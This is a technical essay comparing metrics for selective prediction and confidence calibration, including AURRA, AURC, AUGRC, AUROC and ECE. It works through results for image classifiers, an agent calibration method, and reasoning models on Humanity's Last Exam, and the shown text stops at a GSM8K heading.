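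### How much each answer counts

The logarithmic weights given earlier apply to long tests. On a test of $n$ questions, adding up an answer's shares of the top $k$, the top $k+1$ and so on gives the exact weight at rank $k$, relative to an average of 1:

$$w_k = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \frac{1}{j} \approx \ln\frac{n}{k}.$$

On a test of 2,500 questions, the most confident answer counts 8.4 times as much toward AURRA as the average answer. The hundredth most confident counts 3.2 times as much, and the least confident counts .0004 times as much. Changing the most confident answer from right to wrong lowers AURRA by .0034, about as much as changing all of the 200 least confident answers from right to wrong.

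These weights suit someone who will act only on a model's surest answers, where a mistake does the most damage. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) chooses a metric based on AURC because its authors are mainly interested in errors at low response rates.

The same weights make the area unreliable if some labels are wrong. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) gives an example on CIFAR-10. It compares the answers and confidence from a network trained with an option to abstain (DeepGamblers) with those from repeated runs with parts of the network switched off at random (Monte Carlo dropout). DeepGamblers had better accuracy and AUROC, but Monte Carlo dropout had better AURC.

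Only four of DeepGamblers' 446 errors were among its most confident 27% of answers, but those four raised its curve enough that it lost the comparison. Traub and colleagues looked at the most confident errors of both methods and found pictures that were ambiguous or mislabeled.

With 446 errors on the 10,000 test images, the smallest possible AURC is about .0010. Moving one of those errors from the bottom of the confidence ranking to the top adds another .0010, so a single mislabelled picture can double the area of an otherwise perfect ranking. On language-model benchmarks, a judge that wrongly grades a confident answer has the same effect. It makes sense to check the labels of the most confident errors before publishing AURRA.

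### Estimating the area from a sample

The AURRA of a test estimates the area the model would have on an unlimited supply of similar questions. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* writes that long-run value, in terms of risk, as

$$\text{AURC} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln(1-G)\,\ell\,\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and $G$ is the fraction of all possible answers with confidence no higher than this one's. An answer at the 90th percentile of confidence has a weight of $-\ln(.1) = 2.3$. Nobody knows an answer's exact percentile, but a test shows its rank. The paper proves that the sum $w_k$ is the expected value of the long-run weight for an answer at rank $k$. The usual formula for the area is therefore also a principled estimate.

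The weights of the top few answers remain uncertain even on a long test. By the paper's variance formula, the long-run weight of the most confident answer has a standard deviation of about 1.3, whether the test has a hundred questions or a million. But that answer makes up a smaller part of the total on a longer test.

Short tests also understate the benefit of a good ranking. With a single question, AURRA is either 1 or 0, and its expected value equals the accuracy, no matter how well the model ranks its answers. Small samples give too little weight to the most confident answers and too much to the least confident. The paper finds that this bias shrinks as the sample grows.

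It also proposes a second estimator, with weights of $-\ln(1 - r/(n+1))$, where $r$ is an answer's rank, counting from the least confident. These weights are slightly smaller, so the most confident of 2,500 answers counts 7.8 times the average, compared with 8.4 times under the first estimator.

For both estimators, the paper proves that the error shrinks at least as fast as $\sqrt{\ln(n)/n}$. (The abstract prints $\sqrt{\ln(n)}/n$, which would be much faster, but the proof gives the slower rate.) For a model with uninformative confidence, the error can be worked out directly. The average of the squared weights is close to 2, so AURRA has a standard deviation of

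$$\sqrt{\frac{2a(1-a)}{n}},$$

which is about 1.4 times that of accuracy. Such a model needs twice as many questions to measure AURRA as precisely as accuracy. At 60% accuracy and 2,500 questions, the standard deviation is .014, so a difference of .01 between two such models means little.

The paper tested its estimators on image classifiers and on language models that predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews. It split each test set into batches of 8 to 1,024 examples and compared the batch estimates with the value from the whole set. Both estimators approached that value as the batches grew. SELE, an earlier approximation from *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, stayed too low, and doubling it usually gave a value that was too high. The comparison favours the new estimators a little, since the reference value came from one of their formulas, but that can't explain why SELE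 didn't improve with larger batches.

SELE did much better as a training objective than as an estimator. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 with the ordinary loss, a ResNet18 network had an AURC of .0497. Fine-tuning with either SELE or the first new estimator lowered it to .0447. Although SELE's values are wrong, training a network to lower them evidently has much the same effect as training it with the new estimator.

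Later work builds on the same weights. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) notes that they resemble inverse focal loss, a training objective that puts extra weight on examples the model is already confident about. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* uses the harmonic sums for language models.

Ranking several models' answers together can cause a different kind of error. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) uses cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests a separately trained model on each. Temperature scaling adjusts the confidences in each part by a different amount, so a merged ranking can put one model's answers ahead of another's only because its temperature was lower. The paper averages the five separate areas and shows the merged curve only as an illustration. It also divides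 its area by the width of the range of response rates, $1 - 1/n$, which raises the result slightly.

### Curves that cross

AURRA averages accuracy over all response rates, so it can hide large differences between classifiers at the response rate a user needs. ResNet-50 with a perfect ranking would have an AURRA of .105, against .282 for DeiT-base with random confidence. But on the 2.17% of pictures each ranked highest, ResNet-50 would always be right, while DeiT-base would be right 28.2% of the time. ResNet-50 would stay ahead up to a response rate of 7.7%, where its accuracy would have fallen to 28.2%, so it would be the better choice for someone who needs only a few correctly labelled pictures.

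Curves can also cross when accuracy and AUROC are the same. Consider three models that each answer ten questions:

| Model | Ranks of the wrong answers | Accuracy | AUROC | AURRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1, 10 | .80 | .50 | .697 |
| F | 5, 6 | .80 | .50 | .851 |
| G | 4, 5, 6 | .70 | .43 | .741 |

F has a much larger area than E because its four most confident answers are right, while E's most confident answer is wrong. If the user wants nine answers, however, E gets eight right and F only seven. G has a larger area than E despite its lower accuracy and lower AUROC. Traub and colleagues use a similar example with twenty answers to argue against AURC.

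A deployed system normally runs at one response rate or one threshold, so it helps to publish some points on the curve as well as the area. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a paper on scientific questions, gives the error rate at response rates of 80% and 90%. *ShiftGuard* adds 50% and 70%.

Accuracy at a fixed response rate is easy to compute and always exists. It suits an organisation whose staff can review only, say, one case in five and must let the model decide the rest. The choice of response rate matters, though, because accuracy at a rate of $s$ can't exceed $a/s$. A model with 60% accuracy can reach at most 67% at a response rate of 90%, so we would learn little about its confidence from that point. Accuracy can improve more at low response rates, but it is measured on fewer answers. On a 2,500-question test, accuracy at a response rate of 10% comes from 250 answers and has a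 standard error of up to 3 points.

Other users have a required accuracy and want to answer as many questions as possible. *AUC-based Selective Classification* (2022) notes that this problem can be converted into the one with a fixed response rate, but the published figures for the two can behave quite differently. If the requirement is 85% accuracy, E can answer nine questions and F only four. If it is 95%, F can still answer four but E can't answer any, so a small change in the requirement can move the response rate from 90% to 0.

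If a model's accuracy on the full dataset is $a$, its best possible response rate at a target accuracy $t$ is $a/t$, or 100% if it already meets the target. At a target of 90%, ResNet-50 could answer at most 2.4% of ImageNet-A and DeiT-base at most 31%. PE-Core-L/14 already meets this target, so its response rate would be 100% even if its confidence were random.

Choosing the threshold on the test data makes this figure too optimistic, because the search favours thresholds that happen to do well on that data. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules from mass spectra, instead uses an algorithm that takes a target error rate and an allowed chance of exceeding it, and returns a threshold. The paper then measures the error and response rates at that threshold on separate data.

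### Subtracting the best possible area

Since accuracy limits AURRA, an obvious correction is to measure how far a model falls short of its own limit. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv introduced this as the excess AURC. In terms of accuracy, it is

$$a(1 - \ln a) - \text{AURRA}.$$

A perfect ranking has an excess AURC of 0 at any accuracy, but a random ranking at accuracy $a$ has an excess of $-a\ln a$, which is .083 for ResNet-50, .357 for DeiT-base and .093 for PE-Core-L/14. If confidence were equally useless in both models, ResNet-50 would appear to rank its answers four times better than DeiT-base. Traub and colleagues cite two earlier papers that also found excess AURC still depends on accuracy.

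Cattelan and Silva proposed also dividing the excess by its value for a random ranking. The result is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one at any accuracy, which removes this problem. But the normalisation doesn't change the rank weights. E and F have the same accuracy, so the correction subtracts and divides by the same amounts for both, and F keeps its large lead. The normalised area also doesn't measure how often the model is right. When accuracy is close to 100%, the divisor is tiny, so one confident error can change the result a lot.

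AUROC removes both the effect of accuracy and the extra weight on top-ranked answers, since every pair of a right and a wrong answer counts equally. It therefore gives E and F the same score. However, a model can improve its AUROC by making more mistakes, provided it gives them low confidence. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and has an AUROC of .80, and 100 typical right answers are then replaced with wrong ones at confidence 0. Half of the 200 wrong answers now rank below every right one, so AUROC rises to .90 while accuracy falls to 80%.

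This can matter in practice because a method for producing confidence often changes the answers too. Monte Carlo dropout, for example, averages many runs of a network, and the average can favour a different class. Traub and colleagues therefore argue that a metric should measure accuracy and ranking together, as *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* argued before them.

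### Counting errors against all questions

The replacement that Traub and colleagues propose changes the denominator. AURC divides the number of wrong answers released by the number of answers released. Their generalised risk divides it by the number of all questions, including those on which the model abstains. At a response rate of $s$ it equals $s$ times the ordinary error rate, and its average over all response rates is the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). Lower is better. For right-or-wrong grading,

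$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2.$$

The first term falls as the ranking improves, and only the second remains when the ranking is perfect. AUGRC therefore improves whenever accuracy or AUROC rises and the other stays the same. It is .100 for both E and F and .165 for G, so G no longer scores better than E. In the example with the easy mistakes, AUGRC worsens from .023 to .036.

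AUGRC can also be read as a probability. Draw two questions at random. It is half the probability that the model gets both wrong, or gets exactly one wrong and is more confident about that one. (The paper leaves out the half, but its formula requires it.)

An error that is a fraction $r$ of the way down the list now has a weight proportional to $1 - r$ instead of $\ln(1/r)$. The most confident answer counts only twice as much as the average answer, so one mislabelled picture has little effect.

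Traub and colleagues ranked 13 methods of producing confidence scores on six image datasets, once by AURC and once by AUGRC. They averaged the ranks over 500 bootstrap samples of the test data so that a few unusual images would not determine the order. The top three methods differed between the two metrics on five of the six datasets. Statistical tests on the bootstrap samples showed that both sets of rankings were stable, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences.

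The change in rankings shows that the choice of metric matters, but it doesn't show which metric is right. The change also may not be large in every setting. The malware study ranked its methods by excess AURC and by AUGRC and found a rank correlation of .91. The top three can still change at a correlation that high, so the two findings don't conflict.

The main theoretical objection to AURC is that it can get worse when accuracy and ranking both improve. This objection depends on AUROC being the right measure of ranking. E and F have the same AUROC, but a user who wants only the four surest answers has a good reason to prefer F. AUGRC gives little weight to what this user cares about, because it multiplies the error rate at each response rate by the response rate itself. All response rates below 10% together receive 1% of the weight in AUGRC, compared with 10% in AURRA.

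Accuracy also decides the comparison on ImageNet-A under AUGRC. ResNet-50 with a perfect ranking would have an AUGRC of .479, worse than the .359 of DeiT-base with random confidence. Subtracting the second term of the formula would remove the advantage that higher accuracy gives even with a perfect ranking, but the remainder would still depend on accuracy, because it is $a(1-a)$ multiplied by the amount by which AUROC falls short of 1.

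### The case for leaving accuracy in

The effect of accuracy on AURRA is mostly an advantage for someone choosing a system to use. If all response rates are equally likely, a user of DeiT-base with random confidence can expect 28.2% of the released answers to be right, compared with 10.5% for ResNet-50 with a perfect ranking. A metric that put ResNet-50 first because its confidence is better would rank the system that makes more mistakes on average above the other. Rewarding accuracy also means that adding errors that are easy to detect doesn't improve a system's score.

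The uncorrected area is misleading as evidence about confidence alone. A rise in AURRA after a change to a network, as with Squeeze-and-Excitation, could come from more correct answers, a better ordering of answers by confidence, or both. Publishing accuracy with AURRA lets readers calculate the range of AURRA values possible at that accuracy and see where the model falls within it. For B and C on the thousand questions, an AURRA of .808 is 68% of the way from the value for random confidence to the value for perfect confidence. If the application has a known range of response rates, accuracy should be averaged over only that range. Traub and colleagues suggest the same for AUGRC.

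## Methods that improve calibration without improving the ranking of answers

Some training methods lower a classifier's confidence on nearly every answer. If the classifier was overconfident, its calibration error falls, but its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones may stay the same or get worse. Mixup, a well-known example, blends two training images and their labels in the same proportions, so an image that is 70% cat and 30% dog has a target of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". A classifier trained on targets below 1 tends to become less confident.

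In the PixMix paper, Hendrycks and colleagues compared Mixup with ordinary training and with their own method. They trained a Wide ResNet, a common type of image network, on clean CIFAR-100 photographs. They tested it on clean photographs, photographs with 15 kinds of corruption such as fog and motion blur, and anomalies (images that belong to none of the classes). All figures are percentages.

| Test | Ordinary training | Mixup | PixMix |
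|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, clean images | 21.3 | 21.1 | 20.3 |
| Error rate, corrupted images | 50.0 | 48.0 | 30.5 |
| RMS calibration error, clean images | 14.6 | 10.5 | 7.0 |
| RMS calibration error, corrupted images | 31.2 | 13.0 | 8.1 |
| AUROC for detecting anomalies | 77.7 | 71.7 | 89.3 |

Mixup's large improvement in calibration is on corrupted images, where it reduces calibration error from 31.2 to 13.0. Higher accuracy explains little of this reduction, because getting 2% more of the images right would narrow an overconfident classifier's average gap between confidence and accuracy by only 2 points.

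Lowering confidence improves calibration only where the classifier was overconfident. On CIFAR-10, Mixup lowered the RMS calibration error on corrupted images from 22.7 to 12.1 but raised it on clean images from 6.4 to 12.5. Because the network was right on about 96% of the clean images, its average confidence could exceed its accuracy by at most 4 points, so most of the 12.5 error probably comes from underconfidence.

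The fall in AUROC from 77.7 to 71.7 is only indirect evidence about AURRA. This AUROC measures how well confidence ranks ordinary test images above anomalies such as noise patterns and house numbers. A misclassified photograph of a dog should rank high in that test, because it is an ordinary image, but low in selective prediction, because the answer is wrong. A classifier that gave a confidence of .9 to every ordinary image and .1 to every anomaly would have a perfect AUROC, but its confidence would not separate right answers from wrong ones on ordinary images.

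PixMix improved both calibration and anomaly detection. On corrupted images, accuracy rose by 19.5 points, which could account for most of the fall in calibration error. But on clean images, calibration error halved while accuracy rose by only 1 point. Unlike Mixup, PixMix leaves the labels of its blended images unchanged, so it doesn't directly teach the network to be less confident.

### Testing the ranking of right and wrong answers

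*Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) directly tested how five training methods known to improve calibration affect the ranking, compared with ordinary training. The experiments used four types of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with three runs for each setting. The table gives some results for ResNet110 on CIFAR-10. The calibration error is ECE with absolute gaps, in percentage points, and AURC (1 minus AURRA) is in thousandths.

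| Training | ECE | AURC | Lowest AURC possible at this accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.14 | 9.94 | 2.00 | 90.8% |
| Mixup | 2.97 | 15.05 | 1.74 | 86.9% |
| Focal loss | 1.60 | 10.70 | 2.40 | 90.7% |

Mixup improved calibration but raised AURC by half, so AURRA fell from .990 to .985. We subtracted the paper's excess AURC from its AURC to get the lowest AURC possible at the network's accuracy, and this fell slightly. Mixup therefore made the network a little more accurate, and the rise in AURC comes entirely from worse ranking. Focal loss improved calibration more than mixup did and left the ranking about the same, since AURC changed by less than it varies between runs.

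The evidence against Mixup is weaker on CIFAR-100, where Mixup lowered AURC for three of the four networks. For two of those three, the excess AURC rose, so the ranking probably got slightly worse while higher accuracy lowered AURC. Label smoothing, another of the five methods, raised AURC for all four networks on both datasets. For ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, AURC rose from 9.94 to 24.50.

Zhu and colleagues explain these results by saying that the methods lower confidence on all images, including easy ones, and so erase information about which images are hard. Their evidence is that Mixup and label smoothing improve the overall ECE but worsen the ECE of the correctly classified images alone. The second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because accuracy among correctly classified images is always 100%. Their ECE is therefore just the average shortfall of confidence from 1, which even a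 perfectly calibrated classifier has. The paper's confidence plots are better evidence, because they show that right and wrong answers overlap more after label smoothing.

The group's follow-up, *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024), reports that many popular methods for detecting anomalies make it harder to detect wrong answers. A method that improves AUROC for anomaly detection, as PixMix does, therefore may not improve AURRA.

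### Why label smoothing harms the ranking

Ordinary training sets a target of 1 for the labelled class. Label smoothing mixes this target with an equal share for every class. With $K$ classes and a smoothing level of $\alpha$, the labelled class has a target of $1 - \alpha + \alpha/K$ and every other class has $\alpha/K$. For a thousand classes and $\alpha = .1$, these targets are .9001 and .0001.

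If a network fitted the smoothed targets perfectly, its confidence in an answer with probability $q$ of being right would be $(1-\alpha)q + \alpha/K$. This rises with $q$, so the ranking would be as good as possible. The confidence would be too low, however, at .855 for $q = .95$. Label smoothing improves calibration in practice because it offsets the overconfidence of networks that don't fit perfectly. The harm to the ranking must also come from imperfect fit.

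Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, measured the harm on larger tasks. They trained ResNet-50 and a vision transformer from scratch on ImageNet, changing only $\alpha$. Smoothing slightly improved accuracy when the networks answered everything but reduced it at low response rates. With any of the smoothed networks, an operator would have to reject nearly every photograph to keep the error rate to 1%.

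They also tested the networks on 40,000 ImageNet photographs mixed with 50,889 sketches of the same classes, which the networks fitted less well. The table shows how many of the most confident 10% of answers (about 9,090 answers) were wrong.

| Smoothing level $\alpha$ | ResNet-50: errors (on sketches) | Vision transformer: errors (on sketches) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 168 (74) | 125 (35) |
| .1 | 470 (296) | 260 (102) |
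| .2 | 774 (549) | 357 (161) |
| .3 | 905 (647) | 548 (294) |

At a response rate of 10%, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 98% without smoothing to 90% with the strongest smoothing. Most of the added errors were on sketches.

The proposed mechanism concerns the scores, or logits, that a classifier computes for each class. The softmax function turns the logits $z_k$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

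Training changes each logit in the direction that lowers the loss. In ordinary training, the slope of the loss with respect to $z_k$ is $p_k - \pi_k$, where $\pi_k$ is the true probability of class $k$. With smoothed targets it is $p_k - (1-\alpha)\pi_k - \alpha/K$. For the predicted class, whose true probability is $q$, the difference between the two slopes is

$$\alpha q - \frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

During gradient descent, label smoothing pushes the top logit down by an extra amount that grows with the answer's chance of being right. With a smoothing parameter of $\alpha = .1$ and a thousand classes, the extra push is .095 for an answer with a 95% chance of being right and .040 for one with a 40% chance. If a poorly fitted network currently gives both answers the same confidence, this pushes the better answer down more than twice as hard, so it tends to rank below the worse one.

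The trained networks fit this account. At the same level of confidence, the smoothed ResNet-50 had higher top logits on wrong answers than on right ones, while the ordinary network had similar top logits on both. The derivation covers only single training steps, so it doesn't show how much of the final harm comes from this effect.

The pattern also suggests a repair, since a high top logit at a given confidence is now a sign of a wrong answer. Logit normalisation, which Cattelan and Silva had proposed earlier, divides the top logit by a measure of the overall size of the logits. For example, the logits (4, 2, 1) and (6, 4, 3) have the same softmax confidence, .844. Dividing the top logit by the square root of the sum of the squared logits gives .873 for the first set and .768 for the second, so the set with the higher top logit ranks lower.

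Xia, Laurent and colleagues found that logit normalisation recovered most of the ranking performance lost in smoothed networks and made little difference to ordinary ones. Their explanation is only approximate, because they subtract the average logit before dividing, which would cancel the shift in the three-class example. They argue that the few largest logits dominate the result in practice. Logit normalisation can improve AURRA, but the new score is not a probability, so users can't read it as the chance that an answer is correct.

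Their paper doesn't measure calibration, so the evidence that label smoothing improves calibration comes from earlier work and from Zhu and colleagues' ResNet110 results. The paper's findings may still explain why some highly accurate classifiers were surprisingly poor at selective prediction in earlier comparisons of published models. Many of those classifiers had been trained with label smoothing, which is so common on ImageNet that papers sometimes don't mention it.

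### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling adjusts a classifier after training. It works as follows:

1. Collect the trained classifier's logits on labelled examples that it didn't train on.
2. Find the single positive number $T$, the temperature, that minimises the average of $-\log p$ for the correct class when every logit is divided by $T$.
3. Divide the logits of each new example by the same $T$ and apply the softmax.

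Dividing an example's logits by a positive temperature keeps them in the same order, so the chosen class and the accuracy never change. A temperature above 1 brings the class probabilities closer together, which lowers confidence.

The effect on the ranking of different examples depends on the number of classes. Let $d_k$ be the gap between an example's top logit and the logit of another class $k$. The confidence is then

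$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_k e^{-d_k/T}},$$

with the sum over all classes except the chosen one. With two classes there is only one gap, and a larger gap means higher confidence at every temperature, so the ranking and AURRA stay the same. With three or more classes, several gaps matter, and their relative importance changes with $T$.

Take two images, X and Y, in a three-class task:

| Image | Logits | Probabilities at $T = 1$ | Probabilities at $T = 2$ |
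|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6, 5, 0 | .730, .268, .002 | .604, .366, .030 |
| Y | 1.8, 0, 0 | .752, .124, .124 | .552, .224, .224 |

Y has the higher confidence at $T = 1$ and X has it at $T = 2$. The order changes at a temperature of about 1.18. At low temperatures, the order depends on the gap between the top logit and the next highest, which is 1.8 for Y and 1 for X. At very high temperatures, it depends on the gap between the top logit and the average of all the logits, which is 2.33 for X and 1.2 for Y.

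The change improves the ranking if X's answer is right and Y's is wrong, and harms it in the opposite case. Step 2 never compares two examples, so the choice of temperature does not favour the first case. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, a temperature fitted on held-out images made the ranking slightly worse. Even the best temperature for the test images themselves improved it only negligibly.

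### An AI agent on Humanity's Last Exam

Research on language models often treats calibration and ranking separately. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) lists them as different families of metrics. The survey by Xia, Xu and colleagues excludes methods for improving calibration.

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, measure both calibration and ranking, though they use AUROC instead of AURRA for ranking. They study agents, language models that work through a task in several steps and write Python code to use tools such as web search. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), records the probability of each word or word fragment the model produces during a run. It reduces these probabilities to 48 numbers that describe, for example, how confidence changes between steps and how steady it is within a step. A logistic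 regression, trained on runs already marked right or wrong, then converts a weighted sum of those numbers into a confidence.

The test of HTC used 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and another language model judged the answers. The results are for the version of HTC that drops uninformative features. ECE uses the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy.

| Source of confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
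|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's stated confidence | .656 | .531 | .614 |
| Word probabilities in the last step | .686 | .561 | .604 |
| The same, with temperature scaling | .436 | .278 | .628 |
| HTC trained on MMLU-Pro | .504 | .349 | .645 |
| HTC trained on Humanity's Last Exam | .031 | .090 | .644 |

The calibration error falls from .656 to .031, but AUROC rises only from .614 to .644. The Brier scores suggest why. If an agent gives every answer about the same confidence, its Brier score is roughly the squared calibration error plus $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is its accuracy. With $q = .10$, this formula gives .520, .561, .280, .344 and .091 for the five rows, very close to the reported values. The agent was therefore probably right about 10% of the time. Stating .10 for every answer would have given a calibration error near 0 and a Brier score of .090, so HTC's confidence is hardly better than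 that constant by either measure.

The gain in AUROC could also be due to chance. With about 50 right answers among 500, an AUROC near .63 has a standard error of roughly .04.

Ranking and calibration depend little on each other here. HTC trained on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, ranks the exam's answers as well as HTC trained on the exam itself, but its calibration error is sixteen times as large. The agent presumably got most of the MMLU-Pro training questions right, so HTC's confidences were far too high for the exam, like scorer B's on the thousand questions.

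Temperature scaling did worse than HTC because the confidence is a single number for right or wrong, and raising the temperature can only pull it towards .5. For an agent with 10% accuracy, that leaves a gap of at least .40 between confidence and accuracy. A logistic regression also has a constant term, which can lower every confidence to any level.

On easier benchmarks, HTC improved both calibration and ranking compared with the agent's stated confidence. On SimpleQA, which contains factual questions, it lowered ECE from .121 to .068 and raised AUROC from .655 to .752. On GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, it lowered ECE from .454 to .102 and raised AUROC from .593 to .706. The record of the run evidently contained information about failures that the stated confidence left out. On Humanity's Last Exam, there may have been too few right answers for the regression to learn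 from.

The best method on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI assistants, depends on whether ECE or AUROC is used. A general version of HTC, trained on seven other benchmarks, had an ECE of .118 and an AUROC of .647. A version trained on GAIA had a worse ECE, .142, but a better AUROC, .686. The difference in ECE is weak evidence because there are so few tasks. With ten equally filled bins, even a perfectly calibrated agent that is right about half the time would have an expected ECE of about .10.

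### Lowering confidence only where answers are wrong

Calibration and ranking improve together when a method lowers confidence mainly on the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers a confidence of .95 and gets 80 right, so its calibration error is .15. Lowering every confidence to .80 removes the calibration error and leaves AURRA at .80. Lowering the confidence of only the 20 wrong answers to .20 raises AURRA to .98. The calibration error also falls, but only to .10, because the answers at .95 are now all right and those at .20 are all wrong. The first change is therefore better on calibration error, and the second is better on AURRA.

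Zhu and colleagues found training methods with this kind of effect. They had noticed that late in training, accuracy on test images kept rising while AUROC fell, so they looked for network weights in a flat region, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. They reasoned that an answer stays right after such changes only if the network scores its class well above the others, so right answers should have clearly higher confidence than wrong ones.

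Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) averages the weights from several points in training. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains the network to do well even when its weights are shifted slightly in the most harmful direction. For ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, combining the two lowered ECE from 4.14 to 0.50 and AURC from 9.94 to 5.57 thousandths. Accuracy also rose, but the higher accuracy lowered the smallest possible AURC by only 0.35 thousandths, so nearly all the gain in AURC came from better ranking. In plots of the results, confidence fell on wrong answers and stayed high on right ones.

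A comparison of these methods on CIFAR-100 with a Wide ResNet shows a clear reversal between calibration error and AURRA. It includes CRL, an earlier method that trains confidence to follow how often the network classified each image correctly during training. We converted the paper's AURC to AURRA.

| Training | ECE | AURRA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.19 | .9480 |
| CRL | 3.93 | .9538 |
| SAM | 4.97 | .9568 |
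| SAM and SWA combined | 6.07 | .9592 |
| SWA | 7.61 | .9584 |

CRL has the best calibration of the five methods but the lowest AURRA of the four special methods. SWA is slightly worse calibrated than ordinary training but has the second-highest AURRA. On both metrics, CRL and the combined method differ by much more than the variation between runs. Higher accuracy explains about two fifths of the combined method's lead in AURRA, and better ranking explains the rest.

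## OpenAI reasoning models on Humanity's Last Exam and GSM8k

Zhu and colleagues published both a calibration error and a ranking metric for the image classifiers on CIFAR-100, so readers can see where the two disagree. Language model evaluations often include only one. Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used benchmark of expert-level questions, has a published RMS calibration error for nearly every model on its leaderboard but no AURRA.

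The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the exam with nearly 1,000 outside experts and describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). The exam has 2,500 questions, 41% of them in mathematics and the rest in subjects from chemistry to classics. One question is how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. About a quarter are multiple-choice, and the others need a short, exact answer. Several leading models had to fail a question before it could go to human reviewers. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions qualified for review.

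The exam's filter affects calibration in the same way as ImageNet-A's. A model similar to the ones used to filter the questions will therefore look more overconfident on the exam than on expert questions in general.

On Humanity's Last Exam, each model is prompted to give an explanation, a short final answer and a confidence score between 0% and 100%. Another model, o3-mini, extracts the answer and the score and compares the answer with the answer key. The answer format has no place for "I don't know", so the exam doesn't directly test whether a model would abstain.

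### Why o3 has a lower error than o1

In April 2025, Han and colleagues at Scale AI investigated why OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini had much lower calibration errors than earlier models. The table gives their results in percent, along with the range of possible AURRA values at each accuracy, from uninformative confidence to a perfect ranking. The calibration errors may be a few points too low, because the scoring program may leave out the most confident answers.

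| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Calibration error | Error with random confidence | Range of AURRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.3 | 55 | 34 | 36 | .20 to .53 |
| o4-mini | 18.1 | 77 | 57 | 39 | .18 to .49 |
| o3-mini | 13.4 | 96 | 80 | 42 | .13 to .40 |
| o1 | 8.0 | 93 | 83 | 45 | .08 to .28 |

o3's error is less than half of o1's. o1 gave most answers a high confidence, while o3 used the whole scale almost evenly. But when Han and colleagues plotted accuracy against confidence in ten bins, they saw no clear relation between the two. They point out that on a test where models mostly fail, a model can lower its calibration error just by stating lower confidence on average.

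A short calculation shows how the even spread matters. If confidence has no relation to being right, accuracy is the same, $a$, at every confidence level, and the squared calibration error is

$$(\text{mean confidence} - a)^2 + \text{variance of confidence}.$$

A model that stated 55% confidence in every answer would have an error of 34.7 points at o3's accuracy. If its confidence had the same mean but was as spread out as random numbers from 0 to 100, the error would be about 45, so the spread itself raises the error. o3 has a lower error than o1 because its mean confidence is much lower. If o3 had stated 20% every time, its error would have been close to 0.

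The same formula gives a reason to doubt that o3's confidence is completely uninformative. If it were uninformative and varied as much as random numbers do, o3's error would be 45, compared with 41 for the random baseline, because its mean confidence of 55% is farther from its accuracy than the random mean of 50%. The reported error is instead 2 points below the baseline. Either o3's confidence varies less than random numbers do, or its more confident answers are right slightly more often.

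### What the random baseline can test

Han and colleagues argue that a model must beat the random baseline to show evidence of good calibration. o3's score of 34 is not significantly better than the baseline's 36, and the other three models are much worse than random.

The baseline is a good reason not to treat 34 as a success, but it doesn't test whether confidence is informative. A model with o3's accuracy that always stated 20% would easily beat the baseline, but its confidence wouldn't help in choosing which questions to answer. A model with the same accuracy that gave 95% to every right answer and 90% to every wrong one would have an error of 80, far worse than random, but its ranking would be perfect and its AURRA would be .53.

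The baseline also depends on accuracy. Random confidence has its lowest error, 29 points, when half the answers are right, and the error rises towards 58 as accuracy approaches 0 or 100%. If a model gets 97% right, the baseline is about 55, so almost any confident model has a lower error.

Shuffling each model's own confidences among its answers would be more informative. This keeps their mean and spread and removes only the connection between confidence and correctness, so any significant difference between the real and shuffled results must come from that connection. Shuffling also works for AURRA, where the average shuffled value is the model's accuracy.

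### What AURRA would add

If o3's AURRA were close to .20, there would be no benefit in having it answer only the questions it is most confident about. If its AURRA were close to .53, nearly all of the most confident fifth of its answers would be right. The difference matters a lot to a user, but the calibration error of 34 gives little indication of which is the case.

AURRA could also detect a fairly weak signal. With 2,500 answers at o3's accuracy, shuffling the confidences would rarely move AURRA more than .016 from accuracy, so a value of .22 or more would be good evidence that o3's confidence is informative. If o3 got 24% right in the more confident half of its answers and 16.6% right in the other half, its AURRA would be about .23, clearly above chance. The same trend would be hard to see on the calibration curve, where each of the ten points comes from about 250 answers and has a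 margin of error of about ±5 percentage points.

Nobody appears to have published AURRA for these models on the exam. The closest figure is an AUROC of .614, which Zhang, Xiong and Wu reported for an agent's stated confidence on 500 of the exam's questions. That is modestly better than the .50 expected from a random order. Calculating AURRA wouldn't require running the models again, because it uses the same confidences and grades as the calibration error.

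### GSM8K, where nearly every answer is right

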